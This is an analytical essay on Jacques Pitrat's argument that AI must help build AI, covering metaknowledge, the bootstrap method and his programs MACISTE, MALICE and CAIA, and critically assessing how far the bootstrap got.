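# Jacques Pitrat's argument that humans cannot build AI without AI's help

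## Pitrat's work and the idea of knowledge about knowledge

Jacques Pitrat (1934–2019) was a French computer scientist and the first researcher in France to work on artificial intelligence. He believed that machines could become more intelligent than people, but he came to think that people were probably not intelligent enough to build such machines without AI's help. He expected each system to help its author build a better one, until AI did most of the work. He called this the bootstrap (in French, *amorçage*), a term programmers use for building a system in stages, with each version helping to build the next.

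Pitrat gave a short version of the argument on his personal web page, at the start of his presentation of CAIA (Chercheur Artificiel en Intelligence Artificielle, an artificial researcher in AI), his last program. Prade and Haton (2022) quote the passage in *L’œuvre scientifique de Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)*. Pitrat was struck by how slowly AI was developing. He had no doubt that artificial beings could surpass human intelligence, but he doubted that "human intelligence could ever realize alone such a difficult task". He saw AI systems as the only help anyone could hope for, and concluded that "we must bootstrap AI". He created CAIA to begin that process. He planned to improve the program with its own help, and in a distant future it would carry on AI research without him.

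In the middle step of his argument, Pitrat doubted that unaided humans could build AI, but he offered no proof that they must fail. He used nearly the same words in his last book, *Artificial Beings* (2009). Others have stated the claim more firmly. In a tribute for the CNRS, France's national research organisation, his former student Tristan Cazenave wrote that Pitrat was convinced that human intelligence had to get help from AI. A serious doubt is enough to justify trying the bootstrap, but a claim of impossibility would need much stronger support.

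Pitrat entered the École polytechnique in 1954, became an armaments engineer, and by 1959 was deputy head of the computing service in the army's central armaments laboratory. According to *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat* (Ganascia, 2020), he began a doctorate in AI in 1960, four years after the Dartmouth College summer school that usually counts as the start of the field. His thesis, defended in 1966, described a program that proved theorems in logic using heuristics, rules of thumb that reduce the number of possibilities a program has to try. The program followed the Logic Theorist, written in 1956 by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw. Pitrat's program could also discover "metatheorems". He later explained in *Colloque Métaconnaissance de Berder, 19-21 septembre 2001* (Pitrat, Starynkevitch et al., 2001) that each one condensed a series of rule applications into a single step.

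Pitrat worked at the CNRS from 1967 until he reached the age limit in 2000, and supervised 70 doctoral theses, which Baron and Grandbastien (2022) list in *Introduction (FR)*. In 1968 he published a general game-playing program, and in 1977 a chess program that made plans and could find combinations more than twenty single moves deep. He later worked on natural language and constraint problems. He aimed for generality throughout, because he thought that only a general system could have even a little intelligence. He also saw AI as an experimental science, in which testing a new idea requires a running program. After retiring, he kept working on his programs until the last months of his life.

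In 1962, the young Pitrat wrote that the most promising machines were networks imitating the physiology of the brain, but nearly everything he went on to build belongs to the other main tradition, symbolic AI.

### Facts, rules and an inference engine

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit statements that a person can read, whereas a neural network stores it in a great many numerical weights. Porcheron (2022), in *Jacques Pitrat, la métaconnaissance et le bootstrap de l’IA*, who wrote a thesis under Pitrat in the late 1980s, illustrates the symbolic approach with a small joke about Bertrand Russell. Suppose a program holds one fact and one rule:

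Logician(Russell)

IF Logician(x) THEN Strange(x)

A rule is a piece of knowledge of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude or do this". The inference engine is the program that applies rules to known facts. Here it finds that Russell fits the condition, replaces x with "Russell", and adds a new fact, Strange(Russell). Logicians write the rule as ∀x, Logician(x) ⊃ Strange(x), and the final step is modus ponens, which infers B from A and "A implies B". The new fact may satisfy the conditions of another rule, so a large set of rules can produce long chains of conclusions. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that captured a specialist's knowledge in a narrow field, worked this way.

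The rule about logicians does not specify when to use it. This makes it declarative knowledge, which *Competence in Human Beings and Knowledge-Based Systems*, crediting Pitrat's 1990 book, defines as knowledge that comes with no indication of how to use it. Procedural knowledge, by contrast, includes instructions for its use. Pitrat expressed the distinction by saying that when a rule's conditions hold, a program has the right to draw the conclusion but no duty to do so.

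For example, one rule he wrote for MALICE, his general problem solver, says that an equation is contradictory if the largest value one side can take is smaller than the smallest value the other side can take. So if x + y can be at most 7 and z must be at least 9, then x + y = z has no solution. A program might check for this when it first processes the equation, when the maximum of a variable on the left falls, or when the minimum of a variable on the right rises. A procedural version of the rule needs a separate instruction for each of these occasions, while the declarative version covers them all in a single statement.

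Pitrat wanted knowledge in this declarative form because people can add, delete and correct pieces of it without touching the rest. A program with all its knowledge built into the code would be gigantic, and in practice impossible to debug or modify. But with declarative knowledge, something still has to decide which of several hundred rules to try next, and an engine that tries them all wastes most of its time.

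### Metaknowledge and its two kinds

That problem led Pitrat, in the early 1980s, to metaknowledge, or knowledge about knowledge. In an ordinary expert system, the programmer writes the decisions about which rule to try into the engine's code. Pitrat wanted to write those decisions as rules too. Quinqueton (2022), in *Métaconnaissance ou Apprentissage en profondeur ?*, recalls a 1986 lecture in which Pitrat described an engine whose instructions are gradually replaced by rules about how to use rules. He proposed measuring progress by a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope, defined as the time it takes to halve the number of instructions left in the program.

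Besides efficiency, Pitrat wanted metaknowledge to help programs discover knowledge. He explained why in a reply to Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher and critic of AI, which appeared in the French edition of Dreyfus's book, *Intelligence artificielle* (1984). Builders of expert systems hoped to interview specialists and write down what they knew, but Pitrat expected this to go badly. He argued that people cannot simply list their knowledge, because it is often unconscious and comes to mind when they need it for a problem. Programs would therefore have to discover knowledge for themselves, and they would need knowledge about how to do so.

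Knowledge about using knowledge is the easier kind to write down. Porcheron gives this meta-rule, or rule about rules: if R1 and R2 are rules, and R1 has fewer conditions than R2, then R1 is easier to evaluate than R2. To use it, the programmer records a few facts about each rule, such as how many conditions and conclusions it has. Given a rule with two conditions and another with five, the ordinary inference engine then derives that the first is easier to evaluate, just as it derived that Russell is strange.

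Porcheron adds a second meta-rule, that R1 is less interesting to evaluate if it has fewer conclusions than R2. The two meta-rules can conflict, since a short rule may take little effort to try but yield very little. Weighing effort against yield takes still more metaknowledge, and Pitrat's own programs contained much of it. For the rule about contradictory equations, he set a priority that falls along a logarithmic curve, from "high" when the equation contains two variables to "very low" when it contains fifteen. With fewer variables, the check takes less time and is more likely to find something. Pitrat set such priorities by hand, but he gave the curves few parameters so that the program could later adjust them.

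In his lectures, Pitrat liked to illustrate knowledge about finding knowledge with an example from the work of Douglas Lenat, the American researcher who wrote the discovery programs AM and EURISKO. Lenat's heuristic is roughly that if a concept rests on a set, it is worth studying the extreme cases, in which the set has very few or very many elements. One such concept is "the set of divisors of a whole number". Numbers with very many divisors suggest nothing of interest at first sight. At the other extreme, the number 1 has a single divisor, and every larger number has at least two, 1 and itself. The numbers with exactly two are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, so a program that started with only the idea of a divisor has arrived at the prime numbers.

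The example is a good one, but it makes the method look slightly better than it is. The heuristic supplies two candidates, one of them disappointing, and a person or a further piece of metaknowledge still has to recognise that numbers with two divisors deserve a name and more study. Pitrat's larger hopes depended on knowledge about finding knowledge, which Porcheron regards as much harder to identify and formalise than knowledge about using it.

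### Why metaknowledge can apply to itself

The meta-rule about fewer conditions is itself a rule with three conditions: R1 is a rule, R2 is a rule, and R1 has fewer conditions than R2. If a programmer records its number of conditions among the facts, the engine can compare it with other meta-rules. The engine infers that it is easier to evaluate than a meta-rule with five conditions, but infers nothing when comparing it with its companion about conclusions, which also has three. This requires no special program because the engine treats rules about logicians, rules about rules, and rules about meta-rules in the same way.

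This would not work if the same know-how were in the engine's code. The engine can reason about a rule because the rule is a statement with parts that other statements can describe. To reason about its own code, it would first have to analyse a program, which is much harder. This is why Pitrat cared so much about the form in which knowledge is written. In 2001, some of MALICE's metaknowledge was still in a notation he considered only partly declarative, and he planned to rewrite it in the same form as the rules. He thought the system might then, in the very long term, create new meta-rules with the help of its existing ones.

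Self-application becomes more interesting when the knowledge is about how to find knowledge. For example, Lenat's heuristic for discovering things about numbers could also help improve heuristics. One could apply it to the concept "the set of problems on which a heuristic helps". The extreme cases are heuristics that help on almost every problem, which a researcher would want to understand and extend, and heuristics that help on almost none, which a researcher might delete.

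If humans need AI's help to build AI, as Pitrat argued, then AI must be able to work on AI. In a 1995 article quoted by Porcheron, Pitrat held that it can do so only if it is reflexive, meaning that it can apply its methods to itself. Metaknowledge would make it reflexive. The system would use what it knows about discovering knowledge to find better ways of discovering it, and each advance would speed up later ones.

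The common form allows such a loop but does not ensure that it is productive, since a poor set of meta-rules applied to itself may well yield another poor set. Pitrat seems to have been aware of this. According to Porcheron, he always stressed how extremely difficult it would be to find even the smallest set of metaknowledge for learning that could start the process.

### Where Pitrat stated the thesis

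Pitrat introduced the parts of his argument over several decades. He started with metaknowledge, added the bootstrap soon after, and by 2009 was explicitly doubting that humans could build AI without its help.

- 1984: the reply to Dreyfus, with its call for programs that discover their own knowledge. Porcheron dates it to 1979, but that is the year of the American edition; the French volume that contains Pitrat's reply carries a 1984 copyright.
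- 1986–1987: talks in Montpellier (October 1986) on metaknowledge, and in Strasbourg (1986) and Caen (1987) on the bootstrap.
- 1990: *Métaconnaissance, futur de l'intelligence artificielle*, a book of some 400 pages. It illustrates the bootstrap with the history of the hammer, in which each generation of hammers helped people to make better ones.
- 1995: "Des métaconnaissances pour des systèmes intelligents", in the journal *Quaderni*. Pitrat's stated aim here is for AI to carry out most of the construction of its own final state.
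- 2002: a report from LIP6, his Paris laboratory, with the proceedings of the workshop of September 2001. Pitrat observed that most of the success of existing systems came from the intelligence of their designers, and called for systems that could create AI systems in our place.
- 2009: *Artificial Beings*, which sets out the whole argument in its first chapter. A research report of the previous year, *A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist* (Pitrat, 2008), had already described CAIA.
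- 2013–2019: a blog in English on AI and on his experiments with CAIA. In October 2015 he wrote there that he had spent 55 years on AI research and 30 on CAIA, that much work remained before the bootstrap was complete, and that he did not have another 55 years to finish it.

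## Why Pitrat thought human intelligence was not enough

Pitrat's argument in *Artificial Beings* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines more intelligent than humans are possible.
2. Building them exceeds what human intelligence can do alone.
3. The only outside help available is AI.
4. Therefore, AI must help to build AI.

The "must" is conditional. If anyone ever builds such machines, AI will have helped, but the premises leave open whether anyone ever will.

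Pitrat spent little effort on showing that machines could be more intelligent than humans. He thought it very unlikely that humans had reached the maximum possible intelligence, according to Sabah (2022), in *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat*. The neurophysiologist John Eccles, by contrast, held that consciousness had brought humanity to the summit of intelligence. Pitrat argued in *Artificial Beings* that natural selection shaped the brain for ancestors who hunted, gathered and raised children. People now use the same brain to prove theorems and run large organisations, and it would be a strange coincidence if it were also the best possible instrument for those jobs. This is a sensible argument that something better can exist, but it doesn't show how hard that would be to build.

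### What Pitrat conceded to Dreyfus

When Pitrat replied to Hubert Dreyfus, he already believed that AI was possible and that people were failing at it. Porcheron recounts that he treated Dreyfus's book as the work of two authors. He disagreed entirely with the first, who saw limits to what computers could do, and answered that nobody could show that the human mind was free of the same limits. But he agreed entirely with the second, who expected the field's current ways of getting past its difficulties to fail.

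Pitrat's remedy was metaknowledge, which would help programs discover the knowledge that specialists cannot list, and use it without having it all built into their code. Porcheron credits him with foreseeing the trouble that expert systems later ran into. This credit depends partly on dating the reply to 1979, because expert systems were already in fashion by 1984.

The reply gives reasons why people cannot write down an expert's knowledge by hand. These reasons are not enough to support the later thesis that humans need AI's help to build AI, because a person might still write, without that help, a program that learns the knowledge. Pitrat also needed reasons to think that people could not write a good enough learning program.

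### The limits of researchers and their brains

One reason is that AI researchers, like other experts, know little about their own methods. Pitrat wanted to build an artificial scientist, but complained in *Artificial Beings* that nobody can find out how human scientists work, because their most interesting processes are unconscious. Sabah adds that people can explain their conscious reasoning but not where the intuitions behind it came from. Researchers therefore cannot simply copy their own method into a program, and they have no other model to copy. Pitrat thought that a computer could do many things no human scientist can, but he found these hard to define because he had never seen anyone do them.

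Pitrat also saw a difficulty in the size of programs. He wrote that anyone but the author may misinterpret a program of several hundred thousand instructions, and that an accurate description would take thousands of pages. Jean-Luc Dormoy, a researcher at the electricity company EDF who worked with Pitrat's team, met a similar problem in practice. Dormoy (2022), in *La collaboration d’EDF avec l’équipe Pitrat*, describes an experimental system at the Bugey nuclear power station that explained to operators what was happening when many alarms went off at once. Its builders had to ask whether the system was correct and whether it matched the actual plant. They also had to keep it matching the plant as engineers made small, frequent changes.

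At a tribute day for Pitrat in March 2020, Dormoy summed up the case for the bootstrap in two slogans, "programming is too hard" and "verifying is too hard". He wrote on his slides that people's limits are visible when they solve problems and even more visible when they program. He likewise considered those limits more visible when people design safe systems than when they operate them. The slogans are Dormoy's wording, as is the flat statement that man is too limited to build an artificial general intelligence alone. Pitrat himself seems to have taken verification more lightly. Quinqueton recalls that when a software engineering researcher asked Pitrat in 1986 how he handled proofs that a program is correct, Pitrat replied that the asylums were full of people with bugs.

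Pitrat described the brain's limits in the most detail. Neurons are slow. He estimated that a computer performs about as many operations in one second as a person does in a lifetime, at least in work that proceeds one step at a time. Neurons also adapt slowly. A French visitor to England knows that cars drive on the left, but needs a few days before this comes to mind automatically at every crossing, and almost as long to unlearn it at home. A program adapts as soon as a programmer swaps "left" and "right".

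Other limits come from the brain's structure. Working memory holds about seven items, so listeners get lost in a sentence that stacks four relative clauses and leaves all the verbs to the end. Mathematicians also cannot add a few billion neurons organised for mathematics, whereas a program can acquire a new module for a new field.

Most of these limits concern speed and memory. The publisher's description of Pitrat's *Artificial Beings* (2009) attributes the machines' advantage to the restrictions of our neurons, not to a "lack of intelligence". But people have long worked around such restrictions by writing things down, and ordinary computer programs overcome many more. The comparison explains why researchers benefit from computers, but it doesn't show that they need *intelligent* ones.

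A puzzle on Pitrat's blog, which Quinqueton retells, comes closer to showing a limit of human intelligence. Two mathematicians try to identify two whole numbers between 2 and 100. One knows only their product, the other only their sum, and each works out the answer from what the other says they know or don't know. If neither mathematician knows about the limit of 100, a second pair of numbers, both also below 100, fits the conversation. The solution therefore depends on an unstated assumption about what the mathematicians know. Pitrat concluded that formalising a problem was too intelligent a task to leave to humans. One puzzle is weak evidence for that, but the difficulty is real, and more time or memory would not necessarily remove it.

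### Two pieces of research that a program might have done

In a paper in his laboratory's 2002 report, Pitrat argued that a program could have done much of the work behind two recent pieces of AI research that he admired.

Pitrat's main example was Rolling Stone, a program by Junghanns and Schaeffer that solves Sokoban puzzles. The player pushes stones around a walled grid until they are all in a goal area. The player cannot pull stones, so one careless push against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable. One of the 90 test problems has a solution of 674 pushes. Junghanns and Schaeffer first tried an existing general solver, which solved problems with one or two stones but none of the test problems, where even the easiest have six. They then took a standard search method and improved it step by step. At each step, Pitrat noted a general principle that one could give to a problem-solving system.

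| Change to the program | Problems solved (of 90) | Pitrat's general principle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search with a rough estimate of the distance to a solution | 0 | Start with simple functions that are easy to improve |
| Give each stone its own goal square in the estimate | 0 | Allow for conflicts between parts of the goal |
| Keep a table of positions already seen | 5 | If different orders of moves lead to the same position, explore it once |
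| Prefer to keep moving the same stone | 4 | Try the most promising actions first |
| Recognise simple patterns that make a position hopeless | 5 | Abandon a branch as soon as such a pattern appears |
| Treat common sequences of pushes as one move | 17 | Combine steps that usually belong together |
| Prefer moves that make these sequences possible | 24 | Steer towards situations where a powerful method applies |
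| Learn new patterns from failures on small parts of the grid | 48 | Work out why an attempt failed, and generalise |
| Prefer moves that depend strongly on earlier ones | 50 | Keep some continuity in the search |
| Nearly double the penalty for difficult patterns | 54 | Exaggerate signs of difficulty (a principle Pitrat called doubtful) |
| Restart with a different way of breaking ties | 57 | If a search drags on, try new settings |

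Junghanns and Schaeffer kept the preference for moving the same stone even though it reduced the score from 5 to 4. They thought the idea was sound and that they had been unlucky, and tests on the finished program showed they were right. Pitrat drew from this a principle for managing other principles, which is that one should not drop a sound idea after a small setback but should check later that it helps.

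His other example was work by Schuurmans and Southey on SAT problems, which ask whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Pitrat took just three principles from it. A solver should prefer actions that leave few constraints unsatisfied, that move the variables far from their earlier values, and that avoid leaving large areas unexplored.

Pitrat observed that researchers already knew most of these principles and had used them on completely different problems. He thought a general system could pick from the same "basket of methods" to build a solver for each new problem. It could also tune a program's many settings, which researchers do badly because they lack the time and patience to run all the experiments. In Sabah's summary of Pitrat's ideas, AI researchers are too intelligent and not lazy enough, so they do too much of the work that their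 systems should do.

Pitrat drew the principles from work that was already finished. No program had to choose among them or turn "work out why an attempt failed" into code that works for Sokoban. That step doubled the number of solved problems, and Pitrat called it the most delicate one. Two people had also got from 0 to 57 solved problems without an AI's help. The examples are good evidence that AI could do part of a researcher's job, but they show that researchers lacked time and patience more than intelligence.

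### Slow progress, tools and colleagues

Pitrat's first reason was that AI had developed slowly, and it is his weakest. Progress would be slow if the task were beyond human ability, but also if it were merely hard or if computers were not yet fast enough. In chess, one of Pitrat's own subjects, progress had to wait for faster computers. Prade and Haton attribute the 1997 victory of IBM's program Deep Blue over the world champion Garry Kasparov primarily to computing power.

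In an account of Pitrat's outlook, Sabah also attributes AI's slow progress partly to the way research is organised. Universities expect frequent publications, but an ambitious AI system takes a great deal of thankless work that nobody would publish. Its author has to spend at least half their time on it to keep track of what it contains, and few academics can do so alongside teaching and administration. If this is even partly right, some of the slow progress has nothing to do with human intelligence.

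Working memory limits what one person can do alone, but researchers divide up their work, write down their results and build on tools that others have made. Pitrat's remarks elsewhere suggest a reply. He thought that only a system's author could describe it accurately, and that published papers leave out so many settings that other researchers struggle to reproduce the system's performance. This reply has some force for large, intricate programs such as his own. But Pitrat ran CAIA on Linux, which thousands of programmers have written together with ordinary programming tools, even though none of them knows all of it.

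The premise that only AI can help has hardly any support. Pitrat's best argument for it is an analogy with computers. Engineers designed the first computers, in the 1940s and 1950s, without a computer's help because the machines were very simple. They then used computers to design better ones, and today's computers could not have been designed otherwise. The analogy shows that an invention can become indispensable to its own improvement, but the computers that helped design computers did not have to be intelligent, so perhaps the software that helps build AI does not have to be either. According to Sabah, Pitrat also hoped for unexpected help from computer science and the cognitive sciences, which fits poorly with the premise that only AI can help.

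Pitrat's conclusion that humans need AI's help to build AI is almost certainly true if every useful piece of software counts as AI, but then it is not very interesting, since nobody writes a large program without software. The conclusion is interesting if AI means only systems that take over some of the researcher's thinking, though Pitrat's arguments then make it plausible at most.

### Can humans build the starting system?

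Pitrat's argument also raises a regress problem. If people are not intelligent enough to build AI, how can they build the starting system, which is itself a piece of AI?

Pitrat can answer that the starting system may be far less intelligent than a person, just as the first computers were far simpler than today's. In the 1995 article that Porcheron quotes, he described the usual approach to AI as telling a computer to behave intelligently, which people did not yet know how to do. Pitrat wanted to tell it to behave *more and more* intelligently, so the first version could be much less capable. He can therefore consistently hold that people can write the starting system but not the final one.

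Consistency alone does not make the bootstrap work. The starting system must be simple enough for people to write, yet capable enough to make the next version easier to build, and a simpler system is likely to help less. After that, the human and the current version must together be able to produce each new version. If any step is too hard for them together, the series stops. The premises do not guarantee that a suitable starting system exists, or that people could find it.

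Sabah reports that Pitrat thought AI could overtake human intelligence only if humans were intelligent enough to develop the bootstrap. Pitrat considered AI probably the hardest problem humans had ever tackled, and he was not certain that they were intelligent enough to solve it, even by bootstrapping. Dormoy remembers that at his team's yearly meetings, Pitrat was open about his doubts and even complained about the extreme difficulty of the task.

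With this concession, the thesis becomes a bet about strategy. People probably cannot build a machine more intelligent than themselves directly, but they may be able to build something that helps, so they should try that first. The bet could be right even if people could eventually succeed alone, because a program that took over the experiments and the tuning might get them there sooner. But people must be able to write a first system that really helps build the next one, and Pitrat could only find out whether they can by building it.

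## The stages of the bootstrap and how far they were carried out

Pitrat modelled his bootstrap on the way programmers write compilers. A compiler is a program that translates other programs into instructions a machine can execute. Programmers often write the compiler for a language in that same language, which sounds impossible, because nothing can translate the compiler until a compiler exists. Porcheron explains how they get round this for a language L:

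1. Write a compiler for a small part of L in the machine's own language. This part might allow only one kind of loop, for example.
2. Using only that small part of L, write a compiler for a larger part.
3. Translate the new compiler with the old one. The result runs on the machine and handles the larger part of L.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the compiler handles all of L.

Programmers have to write only the first, very limited compiler in machine language, and each later one is easier to write because more of the language L is available. Pitrat thought the same approach would help whenever people think a job would be easier if they had already done it.

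An AI bootstrap as Pitrat conceived it, though, requires much more of the old system than a compiler bootstrap does, because the old system must also contribute some of the ideas. In a compiler bootstrap, programmers know from the start what the final compiler must do and write every version themselves, so the old compiler only has to translate the new one.

### From a starting engine to a researcher

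Pitrat's plan for AI falls into roughly five stages, which overlap in practice:

1. A person writes a starting engine, a simple inference engine that runs rules in the order in which they appear. It accepts only some kinds of condition.
2. The person adds metaknowledge about how to use rules, which gradually replaces the engine's instructions.
3. The system uses this metaknowledge to compile its rules, including the metaknowledge itself, and then to improve them.
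4. The person and the system develop new versions together. The person hands over each task once the system can do it well enough.
5. The system does AI research alone.

Pitrat's half-life measure applies to the second stage. For example, a hypothetical engine that starts with 8,000 instructions and has a half-life of two years would have 4,000 left after two years, 2,000 after four and 1,000 after six. In general, an engine with N₀ initial instructions and a half-life of T years has N₀ × 2^(−t/T) left after t years.

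The measure ignores who writes the rules that replace the instructions. A programmer who wrote rules quickly could achieve an excellent half-life without any help from the system.

### Porcheron's experiment

Porcheron tried the third stage on a small scale in his 1990 thesis. He wrote 500 meta-rules for compiling a rule language, using 100 to generate the simple starting language and 400 to analyse and compile rules in the final language.

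The analysis first works out which rules can affect which others. For example, a rule might be that if y is a friend of x, z is a friend of y, and z is over 20, then z is a friend of x. Under one of Porcheron's meta-rules, a rule influences another if it adds the kind of fact that the other's conditions test for. The friendship rule both adds friendships and tests for them, so it influences itself, and an engine might run it in an endless loop. The meta-rules collect all such influences into a graph, divide the graph into connected groups, put the groups in order and choose an efficient way to run them.

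Porcheron first tested this on the rules of a prototype expert system at the Compagnie Générale d'Électricité, where he was doing his thesis. The compiled rules derived everything that followed from the initial facts much faster than the same rules did in an ordinary inference engine. When Porcheron showed him the results, Pitrat said they were very good, but that Porcheron now had to apply the meta-rules to themselves.

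So Porcheron had the system compile about 40 of its own meta-rules, the ones that compile the conditions of rules. He then compared three ways of running this knowledge:

- in an ordinary inference engine;
- in the starting engine, using a version in the starting language, with the rules and their conditions in an order he had fixed by hand;
- in the final engine, after the meta-rules had compiled themselves.

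The self-compiled version was clearly faster than the ordinary engine, but only "a little better" than the starting engine. Even this small gain is interesting because the final system worked out its own order, a job that a programmer had done for the starting engine.

But the system gained only speed. The compiled meta-rules contain the same knowledge as before, so compiling them a second time should give the same result, a little sooner. Further improvement requires better meta-rules, and in this experiment only Porcheron could add them.

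### MACISTE and MALICE

According to Ganascia, Pitrat had been working on MACISTE, a much larger system of this kind, since the mid-1980s. In a 1996 summary that Prade and Haton quote, he described it as using metaknowledge to compile both its knowledge and its metaknowledge. Each advance let him write the next metaknowledge in a more declarative form, much as each new compiler gives programmers a more convenient language. MACISTE could also observe its own behaviour, which let it improve itself when it detected errors or inefficiencies.

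The programmer Basile Starynkevitch studied a copy of MACISTE for about twenty hours and described his findings in the 2001 workshop report by Pitrat and colleagues. One small group of rules computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers by Euclid's method. MACISTE turned these rules into two short functions in the programming language C, using a loop in place of a step where the rules call themselves. Given a single command, the system could regenerate all 138,904 lines of its own C code in six minutes.

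This is impressive for a system that one man built, but its significance is easy to overstate. Starynkevitch compares MACISTE with the compiler for Mercury, another programming language. That compiler is mostly C code, and a program generated about 1.5 million lines of it from 300,000 lines of Mercury. This doesn't mean that the compiler invented itself, and the same is true of MACISTE, which generated its C code from rules that Pitrat had supplied.

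MALICE, the problem solver that Pitrat developed within MACISTE, came closer to research. It works on constraint problems, where the task is to find values that satisfy a set of conditions. One is the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. MALICE found the solution and proved that it was the only one. It had to try alternatives at only two points, with two options at each, and Pitrat knew few people who could do the same.

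In 2001, MALICE had 70 rules, all from Pitrat. It compiled each rule into C programs, one for each situation in which it might use the rule. The rule about contradictory equations, for example, became three programs. Pitrat only had to state the rule and list the situations in which MALICE should consider it.

Pitrat wanted MALICE to share the work of designing MALICE. He thought that people are good at discovering new concepts but bad at searching through many combinations and at running and analysing many experiments. A person and a program could therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. By 2001, MALICE was already running several kinds of experiment. If a rule had rarely helped with a problem, it solved the problem again without that rule. Sometimes it switched off a rule just to see what happened. It also made predictions, for example that skipping low-priority steps that had not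 helped would save time without changing the search, and reported an anomaly when a prediction failed.

In one series of experiments, MALICE repeatedly tried the same problem for ten minutes, changing only the minimum priority a step needed before the program would try it. It got through 1 or 2% of the search at almost every setting, but 31% at one intermediate setting. MALICE then tried that setting again with four times the time limit and solved the problem. Pitrat suspected that this setting had happened to make the program consider the variables in a better order. If so, there was something to learn about choosing variables that would apply to other problems too.

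Pitrat wrote that MALICE detected anomalies but could not yet take full advantage of them. It also could not create rules or decide which rules to consider when. Its experiments varied settings that Pitrat had already defined, and it judged the results by measures he had chosen, such as computing time and the size of the search. This work was useful, but Pitrat was still deciding what to vary, which is a large part of research.

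### CAIA's "lives"

CAIA took over more of the work. According to the abstract of Pitrat's 2008 report, it has five agents, or specialised parts, of which three matter most. MALICE looks for elegant solutions to constraint problems, MONITOR supervises MALICE, and MANAGER runs the research and chooses its own tasks. MANAGER can write a program for one specific problem, invent new problems, run experiments, look for anomalies in the results or try to explain why MALICE missed an elegant solution. It also generates knowledge for MALICE to use, which was still largely Pitrat's job in 2001.

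Pitrat kept the early stages manageable by restricting what CAIA had to do. He started with constraint problems, and by 2009 he was adding arithmetic. He also stated the problems in a formal language similar to mathematical notation, so CAIA didn't have to deal with the ambiguities of French or English. He left understanding problems in ordinary language for later.

CAIA ran by itself for weeks at a time. In *Artificial Beings*, Pitrat called each long run a "life" and reported several that had lasted more than three million seconds, or about 35 days, on an ordinary PC. He did not intervene during a life or even look at what was happening, and no bug ever stopped the program. The division of labour at that time was roughly as follows:

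| Part of the research | CAIA | Pitrat |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Creates new ones and keeps those it rates as interesting | Chooses which new domains to add |
| Experiments | Runs and analyses them | Interprets the analyses |
| Bugs | Finds the faulty instructions and breaks out of endless loops | Corrects the instructions |
| New versions | Helps to produce the next version | Decides when to make one and what to change |

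Pitrat called himself the "leader of the bootstrap". He counted about 1,500 versions since 1985, each of which had helped to produce the next. That is more than one a week, so most of the changes must have been small. He usually ended one of CAIA's lives after about a month because by then he had seen more than enough to improve. CAIA could have continued, but he thought it better to make the changes and start a new life. A month of CAIA's work therefore helped Pitrat by giving him a long list of things to do, but progress from one version to the next depended on how quickly he alone could work through it.

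The 2008 report also compares the results of one life with those of human AI researchers. A single problem from Pitrat's blog, which Quinqueton retells, shows how CAIA's reasoning could differ from a mathematician's. The task is to find positive whole numbers A, B and C and a prime number P such that

A × B = 311,850 × P and A² + B² = C².

CAIA first looked for symmetries, meaning ways to swap the unknowns without changing the problem. It treated this search as another problem and solved it with its usual methods, so it was applying those methods to its own work. It found that A and B could be swapped, and added the condition B ≤ A to avoid finding every solution twice.

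Next, CAIA checked which of the numbers could be odd and which even. In all three possible cases, A × B is a multiple of 4. But 311,850 is not a multiple of 4, so P must be 2, and A × B must be 623,700. CAIA went through the 90 remaining ways to write 623,700 as a product and found two in which A² + B² is a perfect square. They are 825 × 756, which gives C = 1,119, and 1,155 × 540, which gives C = 1,275.

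The mathematicians' shorter proof introduces a new fraction, M/N, equal to (C − A)/B, and uses it to reach the answers without going through cases. Pitrat found CAIA's proof clearer, and many readers would probably agree. But Quinqueton points out that the human proof creates new objects for its own use, and CAIA's does not. This fits Pitrat's view that discovering new concepts was still the human's strength. Prade and Haton, colleagues of Pitrat but not his students, thought CAIA was closer to a super-ALICE than to a human brain. ALICE, the constraint solver that Pitrat's student Jean-Louis Laurière wrote in the 1970s, was the model for MALICE.

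### How much of itself CAIA wrote

Two sources give very different answers to how much of CAIA the system wrote itself. Starynkevitch (2020), in *From CAIA to RefPerSys*, measured a copy dated February 2016 and counted about 506,000 lines of C, all generated by CAIA and more than three times as many as in MACISTE. Yseop's *Seminar with Jacques Pitrat, the father of symbolic AI*, an undated account on the software company's website, puts the share of modules that CAIA had programmed itself at about 15%.

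The two figures are probably compatible. The first seems to count the C code that CAIA produced by translating its knowledge, and the second the parts of the system that CAIA designed rather than Pitrat. The 15% figure is more informative about the bootstrap but less certain, because it comes from a listener's report of a talk.

Yseop also reports that CAIA could solve 230 families of problems, usually better than algorithms designed for one family. The account's author and Yseop's founder had both studied under Pitrat, and the account mentions no tests behind the comparison, so I would put little weight on "usually better". The claim of breadth is easier to believe, because Pitrat had aimed for breadth throughout his career. But the account also says that whenever he took on a new problem, he himself tried to add the necessary rules, and above all meta-rules. CAIA then used the new meta-rules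 to rewrite some of its existing modules, which convinced Pitrat that AI was better than people at programming AI.

The 15% gives a very rough estimate of the half-life of the hand-written modules. Suppose the seminar took place 30 years after the start in 1985, and that CAIA had replaced these modules at a steady rate. With 85% of them left, the half-life would be nearly 130 years. Pitrat would have objected to the steady rate, since he expected progress to speed up as the system improved. He also kept adding new modules, which held down CAIA's share. Still, 15% after several decades looks like the slow beginning he had predicted, with little sign yet of the acceleration.

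CAIA also relied on two large programs that other people had written, the Linux operating system and the C compiler GCC. Pitrat disliked such "black boxes" because a system cannot examine or improve their inner workings. He told Starynkevitch that CAIA used only a small part of C and so did not depend much on the compiler. Starynkevitch disagreed. He found that compiling CAIA used about 80% of GCC's optimisation steps, and estimated that CAIA's performance would drop by perhaps 30% without them. This dependence matters less than Pitrat thought, because an artificial researcher could use a compiler it did not write, as human researchers do.

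### The missing starting point

The more serious obstacle was learning. According to Yseop, the question behind Pitrat's bootstrap was what minimum knowledge would let a machine learn by itself and solve any problem. Pitrat never found that minimum. The starting engines he and Porcheron wrote were enough to begin a bootstrap of compilation, in which a system makes better and better use of knowledge it already has, but not one in which the system finds most of its new knowledge itself.

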